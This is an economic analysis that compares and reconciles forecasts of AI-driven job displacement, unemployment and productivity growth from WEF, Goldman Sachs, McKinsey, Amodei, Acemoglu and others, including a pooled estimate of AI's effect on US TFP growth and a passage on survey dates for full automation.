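The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) was published on 3 December 2026. It draws on a survey of more than 1,500 large employers, who expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million displaced ones by 2032, a net gain of 89 million. The previous edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), forecast 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced by 2030. For that edition, employers said which roles they expected to grow or shrink, and the Forum applied their answers to international data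 on how many people work in each role. The Forum warns in the same edition that the results cover only part of the world's workforce.

The 128 million covers five broad trends, including demographic change, trade and climate policy, so only part of it is due to AI. 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new edition, puts AI's part at about 18 million jobs displaced and 19 million created. The Forum puts AI's net effect at a gain of 0.4 million, which is consistent with those figures after rounding. In the previous edition, AI and information processing were expected to displace 9 million jobs and create 11 million. Both editions look five years ahead, and expected displacement from AI has about doubled between them, though the new edition seems to cover more workers.

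The net gain of 89 million is 6% of the jobs covered, so the total is about 1.5 billion. AI would then displace about 1.2% of them in five years, or 0.24% a year, compared with 0.9% a year for Goldman's 9% over ten years. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the US and world workforces, since the Forum's figures include hundreds of millions of people in farming, construction and other manual work.

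In McKinsey's latest estimate, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), automation could reduce US labor demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth elsewhere adds demand for more than 40 million. Much of the adjustment would happen within occupations, but about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, might need to move to a different occupation. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how much that reduces demand for labor.

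That 7% and Goldman's earlier 6 to 7% cover different, though overlapping, groups of workers, so the similarity doesn't by itself support Goldman's estimate. A bookkeeper who loses one bookkeeping job and finds another is displaced but hasn't changed occupation, while one who sees the work declining and retrains as a nurse has changed occupation without being displaced.

In May 2025, Amodei said that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% in one to five years, and that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two later statements. In May 2026, Amodei argued that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do far more of the remaining 10%. A month later, Amodei said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The 10 to 20% forecast therefore may not be Amodei's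 current view.

| Item | Goldman Sachs: up to 9% | World Economic Forum: 128 million | Ramírez and colleagues: 11 million | Amodei: 10 to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Workers | Jobs | Workers | Unemployed people, as a share of the labor force |
| Threshold | Leaves a job because of AI | Job lost to any of five trends | Must leave a declining occupation | Out of work and looking |
| Gross or net | Gross | Gross (the net figure is a gain of 89 million) | Counts moves, so neither | Net of everyone who has found work |
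| Comparison case | No productivity gain from AI | Today's jobs | Today's demand for each occupation | None, because it is a level |
| Country | United States | World, from a survey in 55 economies | United States | United States, by implication |
| Horizon | About ten years, no fixed start | 2032 | 2035 | One to five years from May 2025 |
| Condition | AI raises productivity by 15% | Employers' expectations are right | Base-case pace of automation | None stated |
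| Vintage | October 2026 | December 2026 | September 2026 | May 2025 |
| Kind of number | Cumulative share, upper limit | Cumulative count | Cumulative count with a band | Rate at one moment |

No two columns match, so averaging the four numbers would be meaningless even after converting them all to percentages.

Some rival forecasts are closer to Goldman's. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may hold positions in AI companies, predict that AI will eliminate about 20 million US jobs "over the longer term", compared with the 10 to 12 million they cite as implied by Goldman's 6 to 7%. Goldman's newer figure of 15 million roughly halves that gap. On the same podcast as Briggs, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. Because this is a net figure, it could be compatible with gross displacement of 9%.

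### Converting displacement to unemployment

Goldman's and Amodei's figures become comparable once displacement is turned into unemployment. If displacement runs at a steady pace, then

rise in unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × years each spends out of work

If 9% of workers lose their jobs over ten years, an average of 0.9% lose them each year. If each takes six months to find another job, unemployment rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 percentage points. If the same 9% lose their jobs within two years, the average is 4.5% a year and unemployment rises by 2.25 points. The table gives the rise in percentage points for other combinations.

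| Period in which 9% lose their jobs | 3 months out of work | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Five years | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Two years | 1.1 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The six-month figure is only an illustration. PYMNTS reports that Goldman's own estimate, a peak effect of less than 1 point, is based on the assumptions that job losses are spread over ten years and that most people find work within a year. That peak is consistent with the 0.9 in the top right of the table.

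Goldman's historical data lead to a similar estimate. Each 1% of productivity growth from technology has temporarily raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. A 15% gain over ten years is 1.5% a year, which would raise unemployment by 0.45 to 0.6 points if each year's effect mostly faded before the next began. The same gain over two years is 7.5% a year, which would raise it by 2.25 to 3 points. Goldman has found that the effect takes about two years to disappear, so successive years' effects are likely to overlap and these figures may be a little low.

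The timing of displacement affects unemployment more than the widely reported revision to its total. Raising total displacement from 6.5% to 9% adds only about 0.13 points to unemployment if it takes ten years and people spend six months out of work. If the 9% is displaced over two years instead of ten, unemployment rises by another 1.8 points. Briggs of Goldman Sachs made a similar point in March, saying the economic effects would be "much larger" if displacement came early.

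The result is proportional to time out of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that finding a job is taking about five weeks longer. Adding five weeks to the illustrative six months raises the ten-year result from 0.45 to 0.54 points.

The formula also omits one effect that lowers measured unemployment and one that raises it. Some displaced workers retire or stop looking for work, and official statistics don't count them as unemployed. If a third do so, the 0.45 falls to 0.3, even though job losses are the same. Slower hiring, however, affects everyone looking for work, including people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. With unemployment at 4.2%, a 10% increase in the time everyone takes to find a job would add about 0.4 points, even if AI displaced no one. That is nearly as much as the effect of Goldman's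 9% spread over ten years.

### The disagreement with Amodei

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. If each displaced worker were out of work for six months, raising unemployment to 10%, an increase of 5.8 points, would require displacing 11.6% of workers a year, about 13 times Goldman's average pace. Reaching 20% would require displacing nearly 32% a year. Even if all of Goldman's 9% lost their jobs in a single year, unemployment would rise only to 8.7%.

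Amodei's range is easier to reach if displaced workers can't find new jobs. Suppose that 0.9% of workers lose their jobs each year and all of them keep looking without success. Unemployment would then rise from 4.2% to 8.7% after five years and about 13% after ten. Goldman's displacement figure is therefore compatible with double-digit unemployment, though not within Amodei's five years.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". If so, displaced workers would find it harder to get other work that employers need people to do, and could be unemployed for a long time. Briggs expects new jobs to appear as they did after earlier technologies. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Raising job creation by 5% would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade, enough to absorb everyone in Goldman's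 forecast.

The history is less reassuring for some groups. Acemoglu pointed out that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction. Since 1980 the US economy has generated fewer jobs for workers without a college degree than it did before, and a smaller share of men in that group now have work. So even if the economy creates enough jobs in total, some workers could stay unemployed for a long time. This is a concern because Ramírez and colleagues find that only about one in seven of the workers who need to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining.

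### Automation and recessions

Goldman's evidence on recessions makes it unlikely that workers will be displaced at an even pace over ten years. In the October note, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. One explanation is that firms use recessions to restructure and lay off workers in their less productive areas.

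Data on industries and occupations also show larger job losses when unemployment is rising. A 1% productivity gain from technology usually raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when overall unemployment was rising. Briggs studied 25 occupations, including photo processors, typists and travel agents. Employment in them fell by about 25% on average over five years, and by a further 4% for every point that the national unemployment rate rose. Goldman chose these occupations because earlier technologies had affected them badly, so the 25% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

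Suppose that, over a decade, two thirds of Goldman's 9% lose their jobs in a two-year recession and the other third in the eight better years. In the better years, displacement is about 0.4% a year, and if people spend six months out of work, it adds about 0.2 points to unemployment. In the recession, displacement is 3% a year. Jobs are also harder to find, so if people spend nine months out of work, AI adds 2.25 points on top of the recession's own effect. AI's effect on unemployment is therefore about 12 times as large in the recession as in the better years.

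Goldman's forecast that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point is therefore conditional. It holds if the economy avoids a serious downturn during the transition, or if firms behave differently in the next downturn than in past ones. An analyst who wants an unconditional figure also needs the probability of a recession.

### The US labor market in late 2026

Layoffs are very low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to 7 November, the lowest four-week average on record. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of all employees. Goldman's economists now expect AI displacement to have a larger effect only after 2027.

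Comparisons between occupations haven't shown an effect on unemployment either. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that unemployment had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, compared with less exposed workers. This updates the company's earlier analysis and has the same limitation, that it can't detect a rise in unemployment that is equal in both groups.

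The opposing evidence is mostly about hiring. In September, employers hired 5.4 million people, a rate of 3.4%, which Lichtenberg describes as stagnant. Figures on layoffs and benefit claims don't capture the harm from weak hiring.

Verschuere and Cameron estimate that the most exposed sectors have about 2.9 million fewer jobs than their pre-pandemic trend would have produced, mainly because of weak hiring. But that trend is a poor estimate of what employment would have been without AI. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and some later cut back, and the calculation would count those cutbacks as effects of AI too. Goldman noted in 2025 that earlier over-hiring explained part, but not all, of the decline in technology employment.

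Goldman's own estimates are much smaller. In June, Briggs thought AI was reducing monthly job growth by 10,000 to 15,000. In October, according to 赵, job growth in the most exposed industries had been about 10,000 below trend over the previous three months, and extra construction hiring related to AI had offset most of that. However, service industries that used more AI had begun to show higher unemployment, and the correlation was statistically significant. They also had slightly lower employment growth, but that correlation was not significant.

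The evidence therefore rules out a large wave of layoffs so far, but not a reduction in hiring. It also covers an early stage of adoption. Only 23% of US establishments had built AI into any of their regular work by October, and Goldman expects most of the productivity gains to come later.

### Whether these data can score the forecasts

Amodei's warning is hard to score, mainly because he said only what AI "could" do and gave no probability. If unemployment stays below 10%, a reader who took the warning as a 50% chance would give it a squared error of 0.25, while one who took it as 5% would give it 0.0025. The outcome itself looks the easiest to check, because the government publishes the unemployment rate every month and the five years end in May 2030. Unemployment was about 4% at the end of the shortest horizon, one year, but that doesn't refute a warning that allowed up to five. Unemployment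 could also pass 10% because of a financial crisis, so the question would need a rule for deciding whether AI was the cause.

Goldman's ten-year forecast is hard to score even with perfect layoff data. Fifteen million workers spread evenly over ten years is 125,000 a month, compared with current layoffs of 1.6 million a month. AI would therefore raise the monthly layoff rate from 1% to about 1.1%, a change that is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The statistics also don't record whether AI caused a layoff, and Goldman hasn't said when the ten years begin. Record-low unemployment claims in 2026 are evidence against an early surge in displacement, but they don't help much in determining whether the total will be 3%, 9% or 14%.

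A Goldman forecast with a shorter horizon is more useful for this purpose. In February, investingLive (2026) reported that the bank expected AI-exposed industries to lose about 20,000 jobs a month in 2026. Goldman's later estimates of 10,000 to 15,000 suggest this was too high. The comparison is rough because the later figures measure how far growth fell below a trend, and because Goldman produced both the forecast and the estimate of the outcome.

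McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* tests employers' expectations more clearly by comparing two rounds of a business survey. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting cuts over the following year has since risen to 39%. If respondents overestimate by the same proportion again, about 17% will report cuts, though one year is little evidence for such a correction.

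This result is also relevant to the World Economic Forum's figures, which depend on employers' expectations over five years. McKinsey counted organisations making cuts, not the number of jobs they cut, so its result doesn't show that the Forum's figure of 18 million jobs displaced by AI is too high. The Forum's forecasts for particular roles will be easier to check. For example, employers expect 11 million fewer cashiers by 2032, and employment data could show whether that happened, although not how much of it was due to AI. Checking McKinsey's figure of 11 million transitions would need data that follow individuals between occupations and record why they moved.

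A 2016 forecast shows why it helps to score each step separately. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that year that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Medical imaging now uses AI widely, with more than 500 products cleared by the US regulator, yet radiologists are in short supply. Hinton's prediction about the technology was much closer to correct than his advice about employment, and a single grade for the forecast would hide that difference.

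The next recession would be the best test of Goldman's account of timing. If Briggs is right, employment in exposed occupations should fall faster than in similar past downturns and not fully recover. A decline no faster than usual, followed by a recovery, would count against both the recession pattern and the 9%. The test would need to compare exposed occupations with others equally sensitive to recessions, because clerical and sales workers might lose jobs in a downturn even if AI had no effect.

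## Productivity forecasts converted to one scale and pooled

Goldman Sachs's displacement forecasts all start from one productivity estimate, that AI will eventually raise output per hour by 15%. Four other well-known forecasts have headline figures of 0.07, 1.5%, 0.25 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1.3. These figures differ in units, horizons and definitions, but economists know how to convert between most of them, so the five forecasts can be fully combined.

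The target quantity is the number of percentage points AI adds to annual growth in US total factor productivity, compared with an economy without AI, averaged over ten years from about 2025.

### Productivity and output

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labor and capital together, so it rises when an economy produces more from the same workers and machines. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* splits labor productivity growth into TFP growth (which it calls multifactor productivity) and capital deepening, the growth of capital per hour worked:

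labor productivity growth = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

A rise in TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms buy more equipment. If capital per hour eventually grows as fast as output per hour, and capital earns a third of income, labor productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labor's two-thirds share, or 1.5 times TFP growth. Published pairs of estimates fit this ratio. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), gave 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labor productivity.

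Total output grows in line with labor productivity only if hours worked stay the same. Verschuere and Cameron expect AI to add $2 trillion, or roughly 6 to 7%, to US output in the long run and to eliminate about 20 million jobs, or 12%. If none of those workers found other jobs, output per worker would rise by about 21%. Converting their output forecast to a productivity forecast therefore requires an assumption about how many of the 20 million go back to work.

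TFP is the most convenient target because four of the five forecasts give it directly.

### The original figures

Second-hand tables of these forecasts are unreliable. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists a paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel as forecasting a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, while Karger and colleagues list the same paper at 0.5 to 1.3. Neither range appears in the paper.

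Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used two methods. One assumes that AI will do for productivity what earlier technologies did. Labor productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 points higher in the electricity boom of the 1920s than before the First World War, and US growth was 0.8 points higher in the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s than in the decade before. The other method multiplies four numbers:

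TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

They took low and high values for the first three factors from published studies and kept 0.57 for the last. The low values together give 0.07 points a year, and the high values give 1.24. Their preferred values give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Dividing the historical range by 1.5 gives 0.53 to 0.87 points of TFP, so the two methods roughly agree.

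Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 a median, but it isn't the median of a distribution of possible gains. If each input were equally likely to take any value in its range, independently of the others, the average gain would be 0.43 points and the chance of a gain above 0.68 would be only 13%. Reaching the top of their range, 1.24, requires every input to be at its highest value at once. They had reasons for choosing fairly high values, such as falling computing costs, so 0.68 fairly represents their view. The range of 0.07 to 1.24 is a much less useful guide to how unsure they are.

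The formula comes from Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives it from a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that a cost saving in part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share. With Acemoglu's inputs it gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

or 0.07 points a year. This is an upper limit. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes, gives the gain as "no more than" 0.71%. It then argues that even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that AI can learn easily.

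The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same formula and adds a timetable for adoption. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, projects that AI will have raised both TFP and output by 1.5% in 2035, about 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. The boost to annual growth is 0.01 points in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032 and later settles just below 0.04. Arnon's annual effect is therefore 0.2, 0.15 or 0.04 points, depending on whether one means the peak, the ten-year average or the permanent effect.

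The OECD economists have revised their forecast several times. Their 2024 range for TFP was 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025) quotes 0.3 to 0.7 from a paper that spring, and himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025) quotes 0.3 to 0.9 from the abstract of a later draft. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) give "up to 0.9" in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. The top of the range has risen by half in two years, so the familiar 0.25 to 0.6 is out of date.

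Higher assumed adoption could explain the whole increase. The slides for *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) assume that 23% or 40% of firms adopt AI, depending on the scenario. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) assumes 30% to about 60% for the United States by 2034. Raising the top assumption from 40% to 60% multiplies a gain of 0.6 points by 1.5, which gives 0.9. The G7 paper's US range for labor productivity, 0.4 to 1.3 points, also converts to about 0.3 to 0.9 points for TFP.

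Some other 2026 figures measure something else, although they look suitable for pooling. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper, projects in its central scenario that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 points a year to real income per head. That range reflects differences between countries under one scenario, so its width doesn't measure the uncertainty for any one country.

### From a level to an annual rate

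If productivity is G% higher after T years than it would have been without AI, the average extra growth per year is

(1 + G/100)^(1/T) − 1

Arnon's 1.5% over ten years converts to 0.15 points a year. With annual compounding, Goldman's 15% converts to 1.4 points a year over ten years, 0.9 over fifteen and 0.7 over twenty. Simple division gives 1.5 over ten years, the figure Goldman uses. Compounding changes the result much less than the choice of horizon does, and Goldman gives no date for the 15% gain, which it expects "when fully adopted".

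Descriptions of Goldman's ten-year period also differ. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* assumes widespread adoption "over a 10-year period". In tecunningham's (2025) summary of the bank's original 2023 forecast, the gain arrives over ten years *following* widespread adoption. On that reading, most of the gain could come after the decade the other forecasters consider.

Goldman's own forecast for US output includes a much smaller boost from AI than the full 1.5 points. *Goldman lifts US global long term growth forecasts on AI boost* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) gives the boost as 0.1 points in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034. If it rises steadily, it raises output by about 2% by 2034, or 0.2 points a year over the decade from 2025. Goldman gives two reasons for using the smaller figure. Its growth forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding all of AI's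 effect would count part of it twice, and underlying productivity growth tends to slow over time. The 0.4 points are therefore added to a trend that already includes new technology, while the target here compares AI with no AI. One should not be substituted for the other, although the slow start is useful evidence about timing.

The history of computing also suggests a slow start. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman, who found that productivity got worse for the first four years of the computing revolution and then stayed flat for another four. The boom did not appear in national data until 15 years after the personal computer went on sale. The conversion below assumes that full adoption takes 15 years and spreads the gain evenly over that period. This gives 0.94 percentage points a year for labor productivity and, after dividing by 1.5, 0.62 for TFP. If adoption took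 ten years, the TFP figure would be 0.94, and if it took twenty, 0.47.

| Source | Original figure | Conversion | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up by at most 0.7% over ten years | Divide by ten | 0.07 |
| Arnon | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Annual rate over ten years | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP growth up by 0.3 to 0.9 points | Geometric midpoint | 0.52 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labor productivity 15% higher, no date | Assume 15 years, divide by 1.5 | 0.62 |
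| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth up by 0.68 points | None | 0.68 |

The largest headline figure, 15, is about 214 times the smallest, 0.07. Converting all the figures to annual rates over ten years cuts that ratio to 20. Converting Goldman's figure to TFP cuts it to 13, and using a 15-year horizon for Goldman and the original paper for Aghion and Bunel cuts it to just under 10. Most of the reduction comes from the simple arithmetic of converting to annual rates, but the last part depends on a judgement about Goldman's horizon that Goldman might not agree with.

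### The remaining tenfold gap

Because Acemoglu and Aghion and Bunel use the same formula, it is possible to see exactly where they differ.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
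| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for about half of the gap, the share worth automating for a third, and the cost saving for the rest.

Part of the difference in exposure comes from differing definitions. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from ratings of tasks, while the 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require. That study also gives a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is about the same as the share of output. Restating both forecasts as TFP growth doesn't remove this mismatch, because it is in the inputs.

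Another part may be a misreading. Acemoglu and Arnon both use ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks by how much of each task AI could complete: none, under 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all. Eloundou and colleagues also gave these classes scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to make comparisons easier. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50% of the task, and so left out the 50 to 90% class. Acemoglu also gave the 90 to 99% class a weight of 0.75, while Arnon uses 0.95. Arnon's reading raises the exposed share of the economy from about 20% to 40%.

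If Arnon is right, it makes sense to correct Acemoglu's figure before pooling it. With 40% exposure and Acemoglu's other inputs, the gain is 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 1.4%, or 0.14 points a year. The corrected forecast would nearly duplicate Arnon's forecast of 0.15.

The forecasts really do disagree about what share of tasks will be worth automating. The 23% that Acemoglu and Arnon use comes from a study of computer vision at current costs. Aghion and Bunel note that computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, and that if this continues, the same study implies about 50% within ten years. They are surely right that the share won't stay fixed while costs fall. It is harder to tell whether computer vision is a good guide to language models. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports that Goldman assumes AI will eventually automate 25% of all work tasks,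 compared with Acemoglu's 4.6% (19.9% × 23%). Goldman also counts gains from workers moving to new tasks.

Acemoglu's doubts in 2026 were about adoption. In a conversation published by Goldman Sachs, he said that most employers still lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models, except for coding. But adoption has been fast compared with some of these forecasts. By October 2026, 23% of US establishments were already using AI in their regular work, the same share as in the lower scenario of the OECD economists' slides. The OECD economists' measure covers only intensive use in core business functions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but their slow scenario of 30% by 2034 now looks hard to defend for the United States.

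A less obvious difference is whether forecasts multiply the saving from AI by labor's share of costs. Acemoglu multiplies a 27% saving by a labor share of 0.57, assuming that AI saves labor but not the other costs of a task. Filippucci and colleagues start from a similar 30% and count all of it as TFP, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office. This choice alone makes their gain 1.75 times as large as it would be with Acemoglu's 0.57.

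Filippucci and colleagues also allow for differences between industries. If AI makes software and finance cheaper but leaves construction and care unchanged, spending can shift towards the industries that haven't improved, which holds back overall growth (the Baumol effect). They find the effect is small if buyers switch readily to the cheaper goods, or if workers and capital can move between industries.

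### A distribution for each source

None of the five forecasts includes a probability distribution, so the analyst has to supply one for each. Here each is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), because the formula multiplies its inputs and the estimates differ by multiples. This choice assigns zero probability to AI lowering productivity.

We treat the converted figures as medians. For Acemoglu, Arnon, Goldman, and Aghion and Bunel, we assume an 80% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the median. Filippucci and colleagues gave slow, medium and fast scenarios without probabilities, and we assume an 80% chance of a result between 0.3 and 0.9. Acemoglu's figure is an upper limit, so treating it as a median favors a higher forecast.

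| Source | 10% chance of less than | Median | 10% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Arnon | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.36 |

The five get equal weights.

### The pooled results

| Method | Median or average | 80% range | Chance below 0.1 | Chance above 0.5 |
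|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average of the five points | 0.41 | None | None | None |
| Geometric average of the five points | 0.30 | None | None | None |
| Linear pool | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.99 | 19% | 38% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 1% | 18% |

The averages in the first two rows use only the five medians, so they can't be used to derive a range or probabilities. The linear pool's median, 0.38, need not equal either average. The pool's mean, 0.47, is higher than the arithmetic average of the medians because every lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which puts its mean above its median.

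The logarithmic pool of lognormal distributions is another lognormal. If all five distributions were equally wide, its median would be 0.30, the geometric mean of the point forecasts. The median is slightly higher because the OECD economists' distribution is a little narrower than the others and so has more influence.

The pools differ most in the middle of the scale. Two sources are at or below 0.15 and three are above 0.5, and no source puts more than 27% of its probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The logarithmic pool still puts 49% in that range, while the linear pool puts 18% there.

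The linear pool better represents the disagreement among these five forecasts, which comes mainly from different assumptions about particular inputs, such as whether to count tasks that AI can do 50 to 90% of. It gives a 19% chance of a gain below 0.1 points, which seems a more reasonable summary of the forecasts than the logarithmic pool's 1%. Some arguments do favour the logarithmic pool, since the forecasts now share a target and rely on much the same information. At least three use Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and four use a version of Acemoglu's formula. Because of this overlap, there is also no case for extremizing.

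### Leaving out sources and changing widths

The next table gives the central figure for each method when one source is left out.

| Left out | Arithmetic average | Geometric average | Linear pool median | Logarithmic pool median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Acemoglu | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Arnon | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
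| Goldman Sachs | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Removing either of the two low sources raises the linear pool's median to 0.48, and removing any one of the three high sources lowers it to 0.28. The median is this sensitive because it lies between the two clusters, where the pool has little probability, so dropping one source shifts it towards one cluster. The pool's mean varies less, from 0.39 to 0.56.

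New sources can have the same effect. According to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, the Congressional Budget Office expected in February 2026 that AI would raise annual TFP growth by 0.1 points over the next decade. Adding that forecast, with the same assumed width, lowers the linear pool's median from 0.38 to 0.27. According to an MS2Discovery announcement, the economist Jonathan Haskel's central estimate is a boost to US labor productivity of as much as 1 point a year, or 0.67 for TFP. With both forecasts included, the medians are 0.35 for the linear pool and 0.30 for the logarithmic one.

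The assumed widths and horizons matter as well.

| Change | Linear pool median | Logarithmic pool median |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Acemoglu's 80% range narrowed to 0.056 to 0.088 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Aghion and Bunel's 0.07 to 1.24 used as an 80% range | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Every range doubled in width on the logarithmic scale | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Goldman's gain arrives in ten years | 0.41 | 0.34 |
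| Goldman's gain arrives in twenty years | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Narrowing Acemoglu's range cuts the logarithmic pool's median by more than half, even though his central figure stays the same. Acemoglu didn't publish a range, so the analyst's guess about how sure he is could determine the result. The linear pool's median barely changes. It is more sensitive to the treatment of Aghion and Bunel, because their wide range has a geometric midpoint of only 0.29, which moves much of their probability towards the low cluster.

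Doubling the width of every forecast's distribution doesn't change the logarithmic pool's median, but it widens that pool's 80% range to 0.09–1.2. The linear pool's 80% range becomes 0.05–1.6. Goldman's forecast is missing a date, and the choice of date changes its figure by a factor of two. That choice changes each pool by only about 0.05 points because Goldman has a fifth of the weight.

Arnon's suggested correction to Acemoglu's exposure figure raises the logarithmic pool's median from 0.31 to 0.36. The linear pool's median stays at 0.38, but the bottom of its 80% range rises from 0.06 to 0.10.

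### The pooled number and the converted table

A budget office that needs a single growth rate could reasonably use the linear pool's mean of 0.47 points. It should also test its budget at 0.1 and 1.0, because small choices about sources and widths change the pooled figure by a tenth of a point or more.

For most other readers, the converted table is more useful. It shows two groups of forecasts, and the inputs behind them show what would move someone from one group to the other. A median of 0.38 hides this and is not close to any of the five forecasters' best estimates. The table is also easier to update. When the OECD economists raised their upper figure to 0.9, only one row changed, but a reader who had kept only the pooled number would have had to start again.

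Productivity data may take years to show which group of forecasts is more accurate. US labor productivity has grown by about 1.6% a year since 2019, compared with 1.2% before the pandemic, according to Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate*. Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP converts to about 0.1 points of labor productivity, which would be hard to detect amid changes of that size. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 converts to about 1 point, similar to the low end of estimates for the digital boom of the 1990s, and should be visible after several years. Adoption rates and the cost of automating a task will provide earlier evidence.

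All five forecasts could also be wrong in the same direction. Most of their evidence on what AI can do comes from 2023 models or ones released shortly after, and models have improved greatly since. Arnon allows for some improvement, as do Filippucci and colleagues, but Arnon, like Aghion and Bunel, leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention. If AI speeds up research, growth could exceed every figure in the table, and neither pool gives much probability to that. The linear pool gives about a 1% chance of a gain above 2 points a year, and that 1% comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the upper tails.

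## Forecasts of when machines can do all work

The productivity forecasts above assume that AI does only part of the work. Other forecasters have estimated when machines could do all of it. In the best-known survey, the median date was 2047 under one wording and 2116 under another that seems to mean the same thing. These two dates can't be reconciled by arithmetic, which was mostly enough to convert the productivity forecasts to one scale.

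### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The dates come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It was the third round of a survey run by the research group AI Impacts. They asked 1,714 people about tasks and 774 about occupations:

- "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".
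- "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than people.

For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

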